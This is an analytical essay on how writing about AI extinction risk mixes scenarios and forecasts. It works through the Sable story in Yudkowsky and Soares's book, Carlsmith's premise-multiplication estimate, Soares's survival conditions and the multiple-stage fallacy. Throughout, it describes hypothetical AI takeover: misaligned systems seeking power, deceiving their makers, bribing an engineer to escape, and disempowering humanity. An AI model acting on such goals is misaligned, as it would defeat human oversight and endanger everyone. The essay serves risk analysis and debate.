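# Scenarios and predictions in writing about AI extinction risk

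## What a scenario claims and what a forecast claims

People who write about the dangers of AI often present a scenario, a concrete and connected account of one way the future could go: who builds which system, what the system does, how people react and how it all ends. A forecast is a claim about what will happen. Its author attaches a probability to it, explicitly or implicitly, and events can count for or against it. The same text can be both, and readers cannot always tell which they are reading. This is harder in writing about human extinction than elsewhere, because some well-known authors tell a detailed story, then say they are predicting its ending but not its details.

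The clearest case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025 by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. In his review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes three parts: a case for thinking AI dangerous, a story about how disaster might happen, and a discussion of what to do about it. The story follows Sable, a fictional AI that escapes its makers' control, and ends with everyone dead. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that this scenario "isn't a prediction", though they do predict the extinction. On another page, *Why did you pick this setup?*, they explain that the arguments of the first part, not the details of the story, "ultimately carry the case".

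### The thesis and its terms

Yudkowsky and Soares state their thesis as a conditional, and word it more carefully than their book's title. *Book Review*, a long discussion of the book on the site GreaterWrong, quotes the thesis from page 7. If any company or group, anywhere, builds an artificial superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and relying on "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth ...". The thesis gives no date or mechanism, and it doesn't imply that anyone will build such a system. It also leaves open the possibility of a safe superintelligence built by methods nobody has yet.

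It also contains no number. The reviewer in *Book Review* would accept it with a "probably" before the last word. Alexander finds MIRI cagey about its own probability that AI wipes out humanity and guesses that it is around 95 to 99%. He puts his own probability of an AI catastrophe at under 25%. So people who agree on much of the argument differ widely on how strong a forecast it supports.

Yudkowsky and Soares use "superintelligence" to mean a mind much more capable than any human at almost every problem of predicting the world or steering it towards a chosen result, at least where there is room to improve on human performance. An older definition, written by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 1997 and quoted in LessWrong's entry on the subject, requires an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". A program that can only play chess is therefore not a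 superintelligence, even if it beats everyone. Both definitions concern only ability, which Yudkowsky and Soares insist on keeping separate from what the system would want.

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence would almost certainly be misaligned, because today's developers do not write down an AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and the resulting preferences are, in the pair's words, "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". If nobody can say what an AI will want, predicting what it will do may seem hopeless.

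The usual answer is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. A system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to fill the world with toys could both use energy and raw materials, and both would do better if nobody switched them off. *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (AI Frontiers, 2025) draws a comparison with orangutans, whose habitat people destroy because they want the land, even though most people bear the animals no ill will. If the thesis holds for superintelligence, we might be able to predict what would happen to us without knowing the AI's final goals.

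An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove. Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis is about literal extinction, so evidence for existential risk in general does not necessarily support it.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares predict the end of their story but not its middle, and they justify this by distinguishing easy calls about the future from hard ones. Lincoln Quirk quotes the passage, from the book's introduction, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* and considers it among the book's best. Nobody knows how you will choose the numbers on tomorrow's lottery ticket or which numbers will come up, but it is a very safe prediction that you will lose. Similarly, an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, though nobody can work out where each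 of its molecules will be ten minutes later. In such cases, Yudkowsky and Soares write, "we know where almost all paths lead". Elsewhere they compare AI to a strong chess engine, because you can predict that the engine will beat you without predicting its moves.

Yudkowsky and Soares state the general principle on the website, writing that "When almost all pathways have the same endpoint, that endpoint is predictable." Any particular pathway is probably wrong, because each choice an author makes in writing a scenario can look reasonable by itself, but a handful of such choices makes the whole sequence very unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore sketch other ways their story could begin. A breakthrough in memory or learning might produce a new kind of AI. Progress might stall for years, long enough for people to say that the bubble has burst, until somebody finds a better algorithm. Or there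 might be no breakthrough, and AIs might spread gradually through the economy while engineers patch over their oddities, until the machines are able to push humanity aside. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the ending would be much the same whichever of these happens, and they do not claim to know which will.

*Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?* applies the same distinction to the very distant future. It says it is easier to predict that someone or something will eventually harvest most of the matter in the universe for some purpose, and hard to predict the details.

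A prediction that Yudkowsky and Soares call an "easy call" may not look easy at first, and it can be wrong. They say that the fate of humanity becomes an easy call "with enough background knowledge and careful reasoning", which is a demanding condition. Quirk searched their book for the phrase and lists a dozen instances, including the predictions that your lottery ticket will lose and that superhuman AI will cause human extinction. Another is the prediction, in 1972, that Vesna Vulović would die when the plane she was on crashed. She survived, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention her as a ray of hope.

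The items on that list have different kinds of support. The rules of a lottery fix the odds of winning, and physics explains why an ice cube melts. The claim that almost all routes from superintelligence lead to extinction has to be argued for, and a reader can accept some parts of the argument without accepting the others. Quirk agrees that artificial minds will greatly exceed human ones and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would certainly choose to. It is nearly a truism that if almost all the probability lies on routes with one ending, that ending is very probable. The dispute is over whether the future of AI is such a case.

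### Four kinds of scenario

A scenario's form does not show what it is for, so it is better to ask what the author asserts and what would show the author to be mistaken. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who now writes scenarios for a living, gave an example in *forecasts vs. fiction*, an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun. At a workshop run by the think tank AI Impacts, participants all followed the same instructions to write short accounts of the future of AI. Some, including Kokotajlo, wrote a dated timeline of events starting in the present, while others invented a character and described her day in 2035.

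Someone who offers an illustrative scenario claims only that events could happen this way. To refute that claim, a critic has to show that a step is impossible or that some of the steps cannot occur together. It isn't refuted if events later take a different course. Alexander, for example, objects that the Sable story depends on a "parallel scaling technique", an invented method that suddenly makes the AI much smarter, and he calls this an unjustified assumption. That would be a serious objection to a forecast, because every extra assumption makes the whole less probable, but it has little force against an illustration unless the technique could not exist. It would have force against the thesis itself if every route to extinction needed a sudden jump of that kind, and the story's disclaimer does not address this point.

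Some texts mix scenario and forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares chose Sable's setting because it was "plausible and easy to write", but in the index to their answers about the story they describe its ending as their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible". So the events leading to the ending are an illustration, but the ending itself is much closer to a forecast. On the blog Cold Takes, the author calls a similar story about misaligned AI "my basic default picture" but adds that its details are very unlikely to match the future. This is not inconsistent, but readers have to ask how much of each part the author is prepared to defend.

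A forecast can make either of two claims, which are easy to confuse. The first is that something will probably happen. If it doesn't, that counts against the forecast, and counts more heavily the higher the probability was. The second is that one course of events is likelier than any other single course described in the same detail. This claim is much weaker than it sounds, because the likeliest of many courses can still be very improbable. *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of this type, is its authors' best guess about the next few years, and Kokotajlo, one of them, told Sun that the chance of its coming true to the letter is "extremely small". A critic could refute such a claim only by showing that some other course was likelier at the time of writing, which is seldom possible. In practice, critics check the scenario's dates and quantities, since each is a smaller forecast.

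Someone who writes a planning scenario is telling readers to prepare for it. Military staffs game out a war over Taiwan because it could happen, it would matter, and preparation would help, even if they don't think it likely. Such planners usually write several mutually exclusive scenarios at once, so they can't be predicting all of them. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) does this in its sets of scenarios for advanced AI, and cites Shell's energy scenarios and the socio-economic pathways of the UN's climate panel as models. A critic of a planning scenario can object that the preparations would be useless, or that the set omits a danger it should include.

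A prescriptive scenario shows what would follow if people took a course that its author recommends. In *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and the world puts off superintelligence until 2040. In their launch post, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe the scenario as what should happen, not what will. They do not expect governments to adopt the plan, but they do predict what would happen if governments did. Governments ignoring the plan would therefore not refute it, but a critic could reasonably object that the deal would collapse within a year or that secret AI projects would escape the inspectors.

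Like Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis, the prescriptive scenario contains a conditional forecast, which can be tested against events only if its condition comes true. If governments ban superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares want, nobody will be able to test their forecast that way.

### Likeliest dates and middle dates

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, predicting that someone will eventually do what the laws of physics permit is relatively easy, but predicting when is much harder. Their own story begins as soon as possible only because a story set close to the present is easier to write, and they are uncertain whether anything like it will happen soon. A forecaster who wants to date a scenario has to choose which date to use, and two natural choices can be years apart.

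The mode is the most likely date. The median is the date by which an event has a 50% chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities to the arrival dates of some AI system as follows (the figures are invented).

| Year | Chance that it arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 12% | 20% |
| 2029 | 10% | 30% |
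| 2030 | 8% | 38% |
| 2031 | 6% | 44% |
| 2032 | 5% | 49% |
| 2033 | 4% | 53% |
| Later, or never | 47% | |

If no single year after 2033 has more than a 3% probability, the mode is 2028 and the median is 2033. If she sets a story in the most likely year, she will set it in 2028, even though she thinks there is an 80% chance that the system will not have arrived by the end of that year. The median is later than the mode because the distribution is lopsided, since the system cannot arrive earlier than now but can be late by any amount.

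Suppose next that 2028 passes without incident and she learns nothing else. Her mode moves one year, to 2029. Her median moves to 2036 at the earliest, because half of the remaining 80 points now lie in 2036 or later. She has not changed her mind about anything, though a reader who took 2028 as her prediction will think she has.

In a footnote to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the scenario depicts "something like our mode", and that their median date for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people in all areas, is somewhat later. A forecaster can report a median date because dates can be put in order. Whole courses of events have no such order, so an author who wants to tell a single story cannot choose the median one.

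### What is in dispute

Yudkowsky and Soares's position depends on whether, given superintelligence, extinction is more predictable than the route to it. A reviewer for Lawfare considers the thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers parables and a fictional AI where a reader would expect evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that their argument doesn't depend on the story. But they also write that ten stories, or a hundred, might be more convincing than one, which suggests that they think stories are at least some evidence for the outcome.

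Whatever they prove, stories also affect their readers. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that for some people the danger feels much more real once they picture a particular path to ruin. Quirk worries that readers who dispute the details of Sable's rise will not know whether they have answered the book's thesis or only its example. A third question is whether such stories help people judge the risk or mislead them about it, and one could answer it either way without settling the other two.

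## The arithmetic of routes and outcomes

### One story and all the others

Suppose a story about AI has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the steps before it have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Even if each step had a 90% chance, the story would come true only about 35% of the time. Steps in a published scenario are seldom that likely, because its author has to specify who builds the system, roughly when, and how it escapes their control.

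A story is a conjunctive claim, meaning that it is true only if everything in it happens. Adding a detail can never make it more probable, though people often judge as if it could. The claim that AI will kill everyone in one way or another is disjunctive, meaning that it is true if at least one of several things happens. Adding another way it could happen either raises its probability or leaves it unchanged.

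To get from the probabilities of routes to the probability of an outcome, we divide the future into routes that exclude one another and add up what each contributes. Writing P for probability:

P(outcome) = P(route 1) × P(outcome given route 1) + P(route 2) × P(outcome given route 2) + … + P(unlisted routes) × P(outcome given an unlisted route)

The last term covers every future that nobody has written down. In an invented example, a writer has worked out 25 routes and thinks each has a 2% chance.

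| | Probability | Chance of extinction if it happens | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 written routes, at 2% each | 50% | 96% | 48% |
| All unlisted routes | 50% | 84% | 42% |
| Total | 100% | | 90% |

This writer gives no story more than 2%, yet she is 90% sure of extinction. These estimates are consistent, so a critic can't refute Yudkowsky and Soares merely by pointing out that the Sable story is improbable. But consistency doesn't show that the 90% is justified. Nearly half of it comes from futures she hasn't described, and if only 20% of those ended in extinction, her total would fall to 58%. Assuming 25 routes at 2% each is also generous. A writer with five such routes has covered only a tenth of the future, so her total depends almost entirely on the futures she hasn't described. She can't establish how those would end by describing routes, so she needs a general reason to think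 they would also end in extinction.

The routes also have to be mutually exclusive before their probabilities can be added. An AI could bribe an engineer to let it out and then release an engineered virus, so adding the probabilities of the bribery route and the virus route would count that future twice.

### Routes that succeed or fail together

Lists of dangers usually include several that could happen in the same future, so the total risk depends on how the dangers are related. Twenty routes to disaster, each with a 5% chance of leading there, can give a total anywhere from 5% to 100%. If either all of them lead to disaster or none do, the total is 5%. If they are independent, the chance that none leads to disaster is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the total is about 64%. If no two can happen in the same future, the chances add up to 100%.

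Routes to an AI catastrophe are probably not independent. A reliable method for detecting an AI that deceives its makers would block many of them at once. An AI clever enough to carry out one plan against us could probably carry out several others.

Dependence is easiest to handle when every route passes through the same event or premise, a common step. Then:

P(outcome) = P(common step) × P(at least one route works, given the common step)

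Suppose the common step has a 30% chance of happening, and each of twenty independent routes then has a 5% chance of leading to the outcome. The total probability is 30% of 64%, or 19%. It rises to 26% with forty routes and to just under 30% with a hundred. A new scenario can push the total above 30% only if it bypasses the common step or gives us reason to think that step more likely.

Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis is conditional on somebody building a superintelligence, so it skips the common step of arguing that somebody will. It still requires that the AI act against human interests and be able to win. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges the usual support for the first of these requirements. It concludes that the argument from power-seeking needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes a version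 that strong. If that is correct, more accounts of how an AI might obtain a weapon would do little to support the argument.

### Six premises for catastrophe

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to estimate AI risk by multiplying the probabilities of a series of premises. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. He gave each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones were true. The last two columns below are calculated from his figures.

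| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | All premises so far | Chance that the chain first breaks here |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 31% |
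| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 7% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 8% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises gives about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Both figures predate ChatGPT and are useful here for how he reached them. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also noted that the product is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For instance, somebody might deploy a dangerous system by accident or build one out of scientific curiosity.

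The last column of the table lists the ways in which things turn out all right, and it adds up to about 95%. The same calculation makes catastrophe conjunctive and safety disjunctive, because whenever an outcome requires all of several things, its opposite requires only that one of them fail. Carlsmith added an appendix that restated his argument both ways, to check whether the wording was biasing his numbers. In a shorter version, catastrophe needs three things, with chances of 65%, 35% and 20%. Restated in terms of safety, humanity has three successive chances to be safe, of 35%, 65% and 80%, and the probability of safety is about 95%. He admitted that this was a weak check, since he had got used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

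Multiplying premises can also produce a high number. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares assigned 85%, 95% and 95% to the premises of the three-premise version, which gives 77%, about seventeen times Carlsmith's figure. Most of the gap comes from their different views on how hard alignment is and whether misaligned systems would win. Little of it comes from the premise about when the systems arrive, to which Soares gave 85% and Carlsmith 65%. Soares thought 77% was too low, partly because some catastrophes wouldn't satisfy all three premises and partly because he suspected he hadn't allowed enough for a bias in the method.

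### What has to go right

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), posted under the username So8res, Soares complains that people take him to be predicting an unlikely chain of disasters. He thinks that most possible futures with artificial general intelligence (AGI) contain ruin and that only a narrow range leads to survival. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90% and lists what would have to go right to avoid it.

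The state of the world has to allow a rescue:

- Some way of deploying AGI exists that would prevent the destruction of the world, and it works with early systems no more capable than people could realistically align.
- At least one leading organisation knows of such a strategy and accepts it.
- At least one leading organisation has time to work out AGI and a form of it that can be aligned, then to build, align and deploy the system. Soares thinks this very likely requires either that nobody else can build AGI for several years or that everyone who can is cautious and friendly.
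- No local or global authority flails about in a way that stops the rescue.

The technical work has to succeed:

- There are people who see technical alignment as their job, and their work is a central input to how developers build AGI.
- They notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it.
- They go about the problems in a productive way.
- Researchers can add to one another's work, or the problems don't need a long series of steps, or there is plenty of time.
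- They do much of the work with no AGI to study, or the world holds off deploying misaligned AGI until they have finished.

The organisation that gets there has to behave well:

- The first teams with access to AGI care about alignment in the right ways.
- The bureaucracy can tell real solutions from fake ones, perhaps despite serious technical disagreement, and very likely under immense social and time pressure.
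- People inside can recognise dangerous warning signs.
- Those people have enough influence to be heard, which might take a great deal.
- The team doesn't split in a way that spreads the technology to other organisations.
- It doesn't leak the technology by any other means.
- It doesn't leak insights beforehand, at least where keeping them secret would buy time for alignment.

That makes sixteen conditions. Soares doesn't give them separate probabilities, and he calls the list a toy model. If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, the chance of meeting them all would be about 3%. But he says some can compensate for others, as when good enough technical solutions make up for a badly run team. Humanity might also avoid the alignment problem, for example by learning to copy human brains into computers first, so there is a limit to how much these conditions can lower the chance of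 survival. He leaves out deliberate misuse, which he thinks would be much more manageable if people had dealt with everything else.

The commenter titotal objected that the list omits the premise that an early rogue AI would inevitably defeat us. If such an AI could try and fail, humanity might survive without having met the list's conditions. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that human reasoning is poor enough for early AGI to outclass it. He cited the board game Go, where by his account the last time a professional beat the best program came one year after a program first beat a professional. That is evidence for the premise, but Soares's list still depends on it, so anyone using his list, like anyone using Carlsmith's, has to estimate the chance that the AI wins.

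### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky distrusts estimates made by listing stages and multiplying their probabilities. He calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy, and his stock example is about Donald Trump. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on Arbital, a website to which Yudkowsky contributed, the statistician Nate Silver wrote in August 2015 that Trump would have to survive six stages to win the Republican nomination. They began with an initial free-for-all, continued through heavier scrutiny and the early primaries, and ended with a contest for delegates and an endgame at the convention. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each stage, and so at most about 2% overall. By late the following March, Trump had passed four of the six. On Silver's figures he then had a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at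 75%.

A low estimate in August may have been reasonable, as Arbital allows, since Trump's nomination surprised many people. The 50% for the late stages is more doubtful. A candidate who has already won the early stages is probably much stronger than he looked at the start, and Silver's later figures should have reflected that. Silver surely knew that he needed conditional probabilities, but it is hard to imagine how much we would change our minds after a surprise that hasn't happened.

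Multiplying the figures gives the right probability for the whole chain if each figure is the right probability given all the earlier stages. Errors come from the figures and the choice of stages. Some stages may be optional, as when Trump won enough delegates that he never had to fight at the convention. People also avoid extreme probabilities, and the effect compounds. If the right probability for each of six stages is 95%, the chain has a 74% chance, but a forecaster who writes 80% for each will get 26%. A sceptic can also lower the result by splitting a stage in two.

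Yudkowsky says that he has never reasoned this way and advises others not to. This seems too strong, because a forecaster who never writes the stages down won't find out that she has skipped one. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman defends his own estimate for cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them later), which Yudkowsky had used as an example. Kaufman says he wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would make him sign up, so he had no motive to add extra stages. He argues that such a model makes a forecaster think through the steps when there is little else to go on. Carlsmith, who discusses the fallacy in his report, adds that when an argument has very few premises, it can be hard to see how much it requires.

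A recent exchange over Yudkowsky and Soares's book shows how hard the dispute is to settle. In a review of the book, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training then leaves them catastrophically misaligned, 30% that better methods don't fix this either, 40% that people don't shut the project down after a near miss, and 80% that the AI could then kill or disempower everyone. The product is 2.6%. He knew about the fallacy and answered that he had conditioned every figure on the failure of the earlier safeguards. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that saying so is not enough. Harms seems right about at least one pair of stages. If ordinary training failed to produce aligned AI, we would learn that alignment is harder than Bentham's Bulldog expects, and his 70% confidence in the better methods ought to drop. If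 it dropped to 40%, the total would double to about 5%, which is still far below Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate.

Harms also objects that the five stages leave out other routes to the same outcome. People might use an obedient superintelligence to build a biological weapon, which Bentham's Bulldog had estimated separately at 8%. Humans might also be gradually outcompeted without any AI revolting. Neither route passes through all five stages, so the 2.6% covers only part of the danger from superintelligence.

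### The same mistake in reverse

Harms ridicules the habit of assigning a routine figure to each stage by imagining someone who asks whether humanity will survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. This person knows nothing in particular about a distant year such as 2093, and 99% feels reasonable. Multiplying the hundred figures gives a 37% chance of survival, and so a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone. Harms means this as a warning to an optimist, but it applies to pessimists too, because either outcome looks unlikely if we divide the path to it into enough stages.

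Soares raises this objection himself. He has warned others about the multiple-stage fallacy, and he asks whether he has committed the "dual fallacy" by listing many things that must all go right. He agrees that these things are correlated, because a civilisation that solves one of the problems has shown some competence and is more likely to solve the next.

The size of the effect can be worked out. Suppose there are five hurdles and humanity has a 50% chance of clearing each. If they are independent, it clears all five about 3% of the time. Now suppose instead that half of possible worlds are competent and clear each hurdle 90% of the time, while the other half are incompetent and clear each 10% of the time. The chance at any one hurdle, considered alone, is still 50%. But the chance of clearing all five is

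0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%

or about ten times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the competent worlds. Seen from inside such a world, the odds improve along the way. The first hurdle is an even bet, but clearing it is strong evidence of competence, so the chance at the second is 82%, at the third 89%, and at the last two about 90%. Someone who wrote 50% for all five would be making the mistake that Yudkowsky attributes to Silver, except that here it would make her too pessimistic about humanity.

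Soares says that however many problems he adds to his list, his estimate of survival cannot fall below the chance that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be. This is right for his own list, but in general it holds only if a competent humanity would solve almost all the problems. If there were sixteen problems instead of five, and a competent humanity still had a 90% chance of solving each, it would solve them all less than a fifth of the time, and the overall chance of survival would be about 9%. That is still much higher than the chance of about one in 65,000 if the problems were independent coin tosses.

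Soares remains pessimistic because of the kind of world he thinks we live in. He cites the American government's response to COVID-19, when, by his account, it banned private testing, seized protective equipment that states had bought, and told citizens not to use any. If only a tenth of possible worlds were competent, the chance of clearing five hurdles would fall from 30% to 6%. His pessimism therefore depends less on the length of his list, and more on his judgement of human institutions, than it first appears. A reader who disagrees with him about those institutions can accept every item on the list and still expect humanity to survive.

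Lists of dangers can mislead in a similar way. A reader who hesitates to give any danger less than 5% will put the chance that at least one of twenty independent dangers occurs at about 64%, even if each deserves 1% and the true chance is about 18%.

### Which outcome is the default

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) includes a comment by Jack Rabuck on Dwarkesh Patel's long podcast interview with Yudkowsky. Rabuck thought the two were talking past each other. Patel pictured the end of humanity as a chain of events that we could stop by breaking any link, while Yudkowsky pictured our survival as the chain, so that any broken link would kill us. Each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. Since any conjunctive claim has a disjunctive opposite, calling doom "conjunctive" or "disjunctive" does not by itself settle how likely it is. The choice of word reflects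 which outcome the speaker expects by default, if nobody does anything special.

Treating an outcome as the default needs a justification, such as a record of similar cases. MIRI concedes that NASA's rockets usually fly although a great many things have to go right at once, so having many ways to fail, any one of which is enough, is not conclusive grounds for expecting failure. The rockets' record shows that engineers can get all of those things right. Someone who treats human survival as the default can point out that we have survived every earlier technology. But none of those technologies was more intelligent than we are, so Yudkowsky would say that they are the wrong cases to compare with AI.

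The other source is a process that leads to one outcome without anyone aiming at it. The rules of a lottery make losing likely in this way, and Yudkowsky remarks that you can't claim a 50% chance of winning just because you will either win or not. Applying this to AI, he says that the less we can trust any argument about the future, the more we should expect the solar system to end up in a random arrangement, and almost no arrangements have humans in them. He offers this as an aid to intuition, and it would fail as a complete argument. Almost no arrangements of matter contain London either, yet we confidently expect to find London next year, because it is there now and the things that happen to cities seldom remove them. Ignorance makes extinction the default only if we already have reason to think that a superintelligence would remove what now keeps people alive.

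In a conversation that MIRI reproduces, Aryeh Englander pressed Yudkowsky on a related point. He asked whether uncertainty about Yudkowsky's picture of the world might help us, even if uncertainty within it may not. The sum over routes works here too, with rival theories in place of routes. Suppose that Yudkowsky's theory implies a 95% chance of doom and its rivals imply 10%. Someone who gives the rivals a 20% chance of being right should then put doom at 78%, and to stay above 90% she can give them no more than about 6%. Yudkowsky replied that optimists with their own theories will turn up whether or not humanity is doomed, so their existence is hardly evidence. This is a fair objection to counting optimists, but it doesn't show that their theories are wrong, and Englander remained unsure why Yudkowsky was so confident in his own theory.

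The case for treating extinction as the default has to rest on two premises that all the scenarios share, that a misaligned AI would want what we need to live and that it would be able to take it. Readers who accept both will naturally think many things must go right for us to survive. Those who doubt that most misaligned goals would lead an AI to seize power will think extinction requires a chain of things to go wrong, and they may still think so after reading many scenarios in which the AI has already decided to seize power.

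## When an outcome can be predicted and the route cannot

For both the melting ice cube and the winning chess engine, the outcome is easier to predict than the route to it. At least four mechanisms produce this pattern: equilibrium, averaging, absorbing states and the pursuit of a goal. They work differently and fail under different conditions, so an example of one does little to support a prediction that relies on another.

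Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a lottery ticket, which is almost certain to lose even though nothing pushes the draw towards a losing result. In a lottery where players choose six numbers out of 49, a ticket wins the jackpot in only one of 13,983,816 possible draws. Losing is predictable because nearly all the draws are losing ones and the machine makes every draw equally likely. If the draws weren't equally likely, we could learn very little from counting them.

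### Equilibrium

If you drop a 20-gram ice cube at 0°C into 200 grams of water at 80°C in a well-insulated cup, the final temperature will be about 65°C, wherever in the cup the cube lands. Melting the cube takes about 6,700 joules, and the water gives up about 840 joules for each degree it cools. We get the final temperature by setting the heat the water loses equal to the heat the ice gains.

The calculation works because the total energy stays the same and because collisions, on average, pass energy from hotter matter to colder. There are also vastly more ways to spread the energy evenly through the cup than to leave the water hot and the ice frozen. A forecaster doesn't need to know the positions of the molecules, but she does need to know how much water and ice there is. This much water holds only enough heat to melt about 200 grams of ice, so part of a 300-gram block would stay frozen.

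Chemical reactions settle in a similar way. Suppose substance A turns into substance B at a rate of 0.3 per minute, and B turns back into A at 0.1 per minute. The mixture stops changing when the two flows are equal, which happens at three parts B to one part A. After ten minutes, the starting point hardly matters, since the mixture is 74% B if we start with pure A and 75% B if we start with pure B.

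This kind of prediction fails if something supplies energy. Ice in a freezer lasts as long as the freezer has power, and a living body stays far from equilibrium for decades because it takes in food. A system can also get stuck. Water is far more stable than a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen, but the mixture can sit in a jar at room temperature for years until a spark ignites it. So we need to know both where a system would settle and that it can get there in the time in question.

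### Averaging

Nobody can say what the temperature will be on a particular day in July several years from now, but the average for July is much easier to predict. Suppose that July temperatures in some town vary around 20°C with a standard deviation of 4°C. To be right 95% of the time about a single distant day, a forecaster has to give a range of about 12 to 28°C. Thirty Julys contain 930 days. Since warm and cold spells tend to last, we might count each week as one independent observation, which leaves about 133. The standard deviation of the average is then 4 divided by the square root of 133, or about 0.35°C, so the forecaster's 95% range for the thirty-July average is about 19.3 to 20.7°C.

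The range narrows because independent errors in opposite directions cancel out. Errors that affect every day in the same direction don't cancel, however many days we add. In climate forecasts, the main error of this kind comes from the forcing, the outside influences that push the whole system one way, such as future greenhouse gas emissions. In 2021 the UN's climate panel's best estimates of warming by the end of this century ranged from 1.4°C to 4.4°C above the 1850–1900 level, depending on emissions. We can use physics to calculate the temperature that would result from an emissions path, but not to predict which path governments and companies will choose.

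Averaging also helps predict only averages and totals. If each of a million drivers independently has a 5% chance of crashing next year, an insurer can expect between about 49,600 and 50,400 of them to crash, but can't tell which ones. Human extinction can happen only once, so averaging makes it predictable only if it would result from many small events whose differences cancel out.

### Absorbing states

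An absorbing state is one that a system can enter but never leave, such as the decayed state of a radioactive atom. An atom with a half-life of one minute has an even chance of decaying in the next minute, however long it has already survived. We can't predict when it will decay, but it will almost certainly do so within an hour, because the chance of it surviving sixty minutes is less than one in a billion billion.

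Many claims that something will happen "sooner or later" rely on this reasoning. An event's hazard is the chance that it happens in a given year if it hasn't happened already. With a constant hazard of 1%, as in Harms's example, the chance that the event happens within a century is about 63%, and it approaches certainty over longer periods. But if the hazard starts at 1% and shrinks by 5% every year, the hazards for all future years add up to only 0.01 ÷ 0.05, or 0.2, and the chance that the event ever happens is about 18%.

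An event can be certain to happen eventually even if its yearly hazard keeps shrinking, provided the hazard shrinks slowly enough. If the hazard is 1 in 100 in the first year, 1 in 101 in the second, 1 in 102 in the third and so on, the chance of surviving N years is 99 ÷ (99 + N). That chance falls towards zero, though it takes nearly ten thousand years to reach 1%. In general, an event is bound to happen if its yearly hazards add up to infinity.

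| Years | Constant hazard of 1% | Hazard of 1/100, 1/101, 1/102 … | Hazard of 1%, shrinking by 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| 50 | 39% | 34% | 17% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 18% |
| 500 | 99% | 83% | 18% |

After ten years the three columns are almost the same, so a forecaster could not tell from ten years of experience which one described her situation. She needs a reason to think that the hazard will persist. For the atom, physics provides that reason, because an atom's chance of decaying doesn't depend on its age. Such a reason is harder to find in human affairs, where people often respond to near misses by changing whatever caused them, although they can also make things more dangerous.

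The reasoning also fails if the system can end up permanently in a different state. Suppose a ship has a 1% chance of sinking each year and a 2% chance of being scrapped. It is certain to be sunk or scrapped eventually, but only about one such ship in three will sink. Extinction is clearly an absorbing state, meaning that it would be permanent, but this doesn't show whether it is likely.

### Agents with goals

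Yudkowsky described the fourth mechanism in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), long before his book with Soares. He imagines the chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves. In any given position, he would guess the same next move for both, the one that looked best to him. He says that believing Kasparov is the better player means putting more probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won. There are a vast number of these, so the prediction is vague, but a draw or a loss would count against it.

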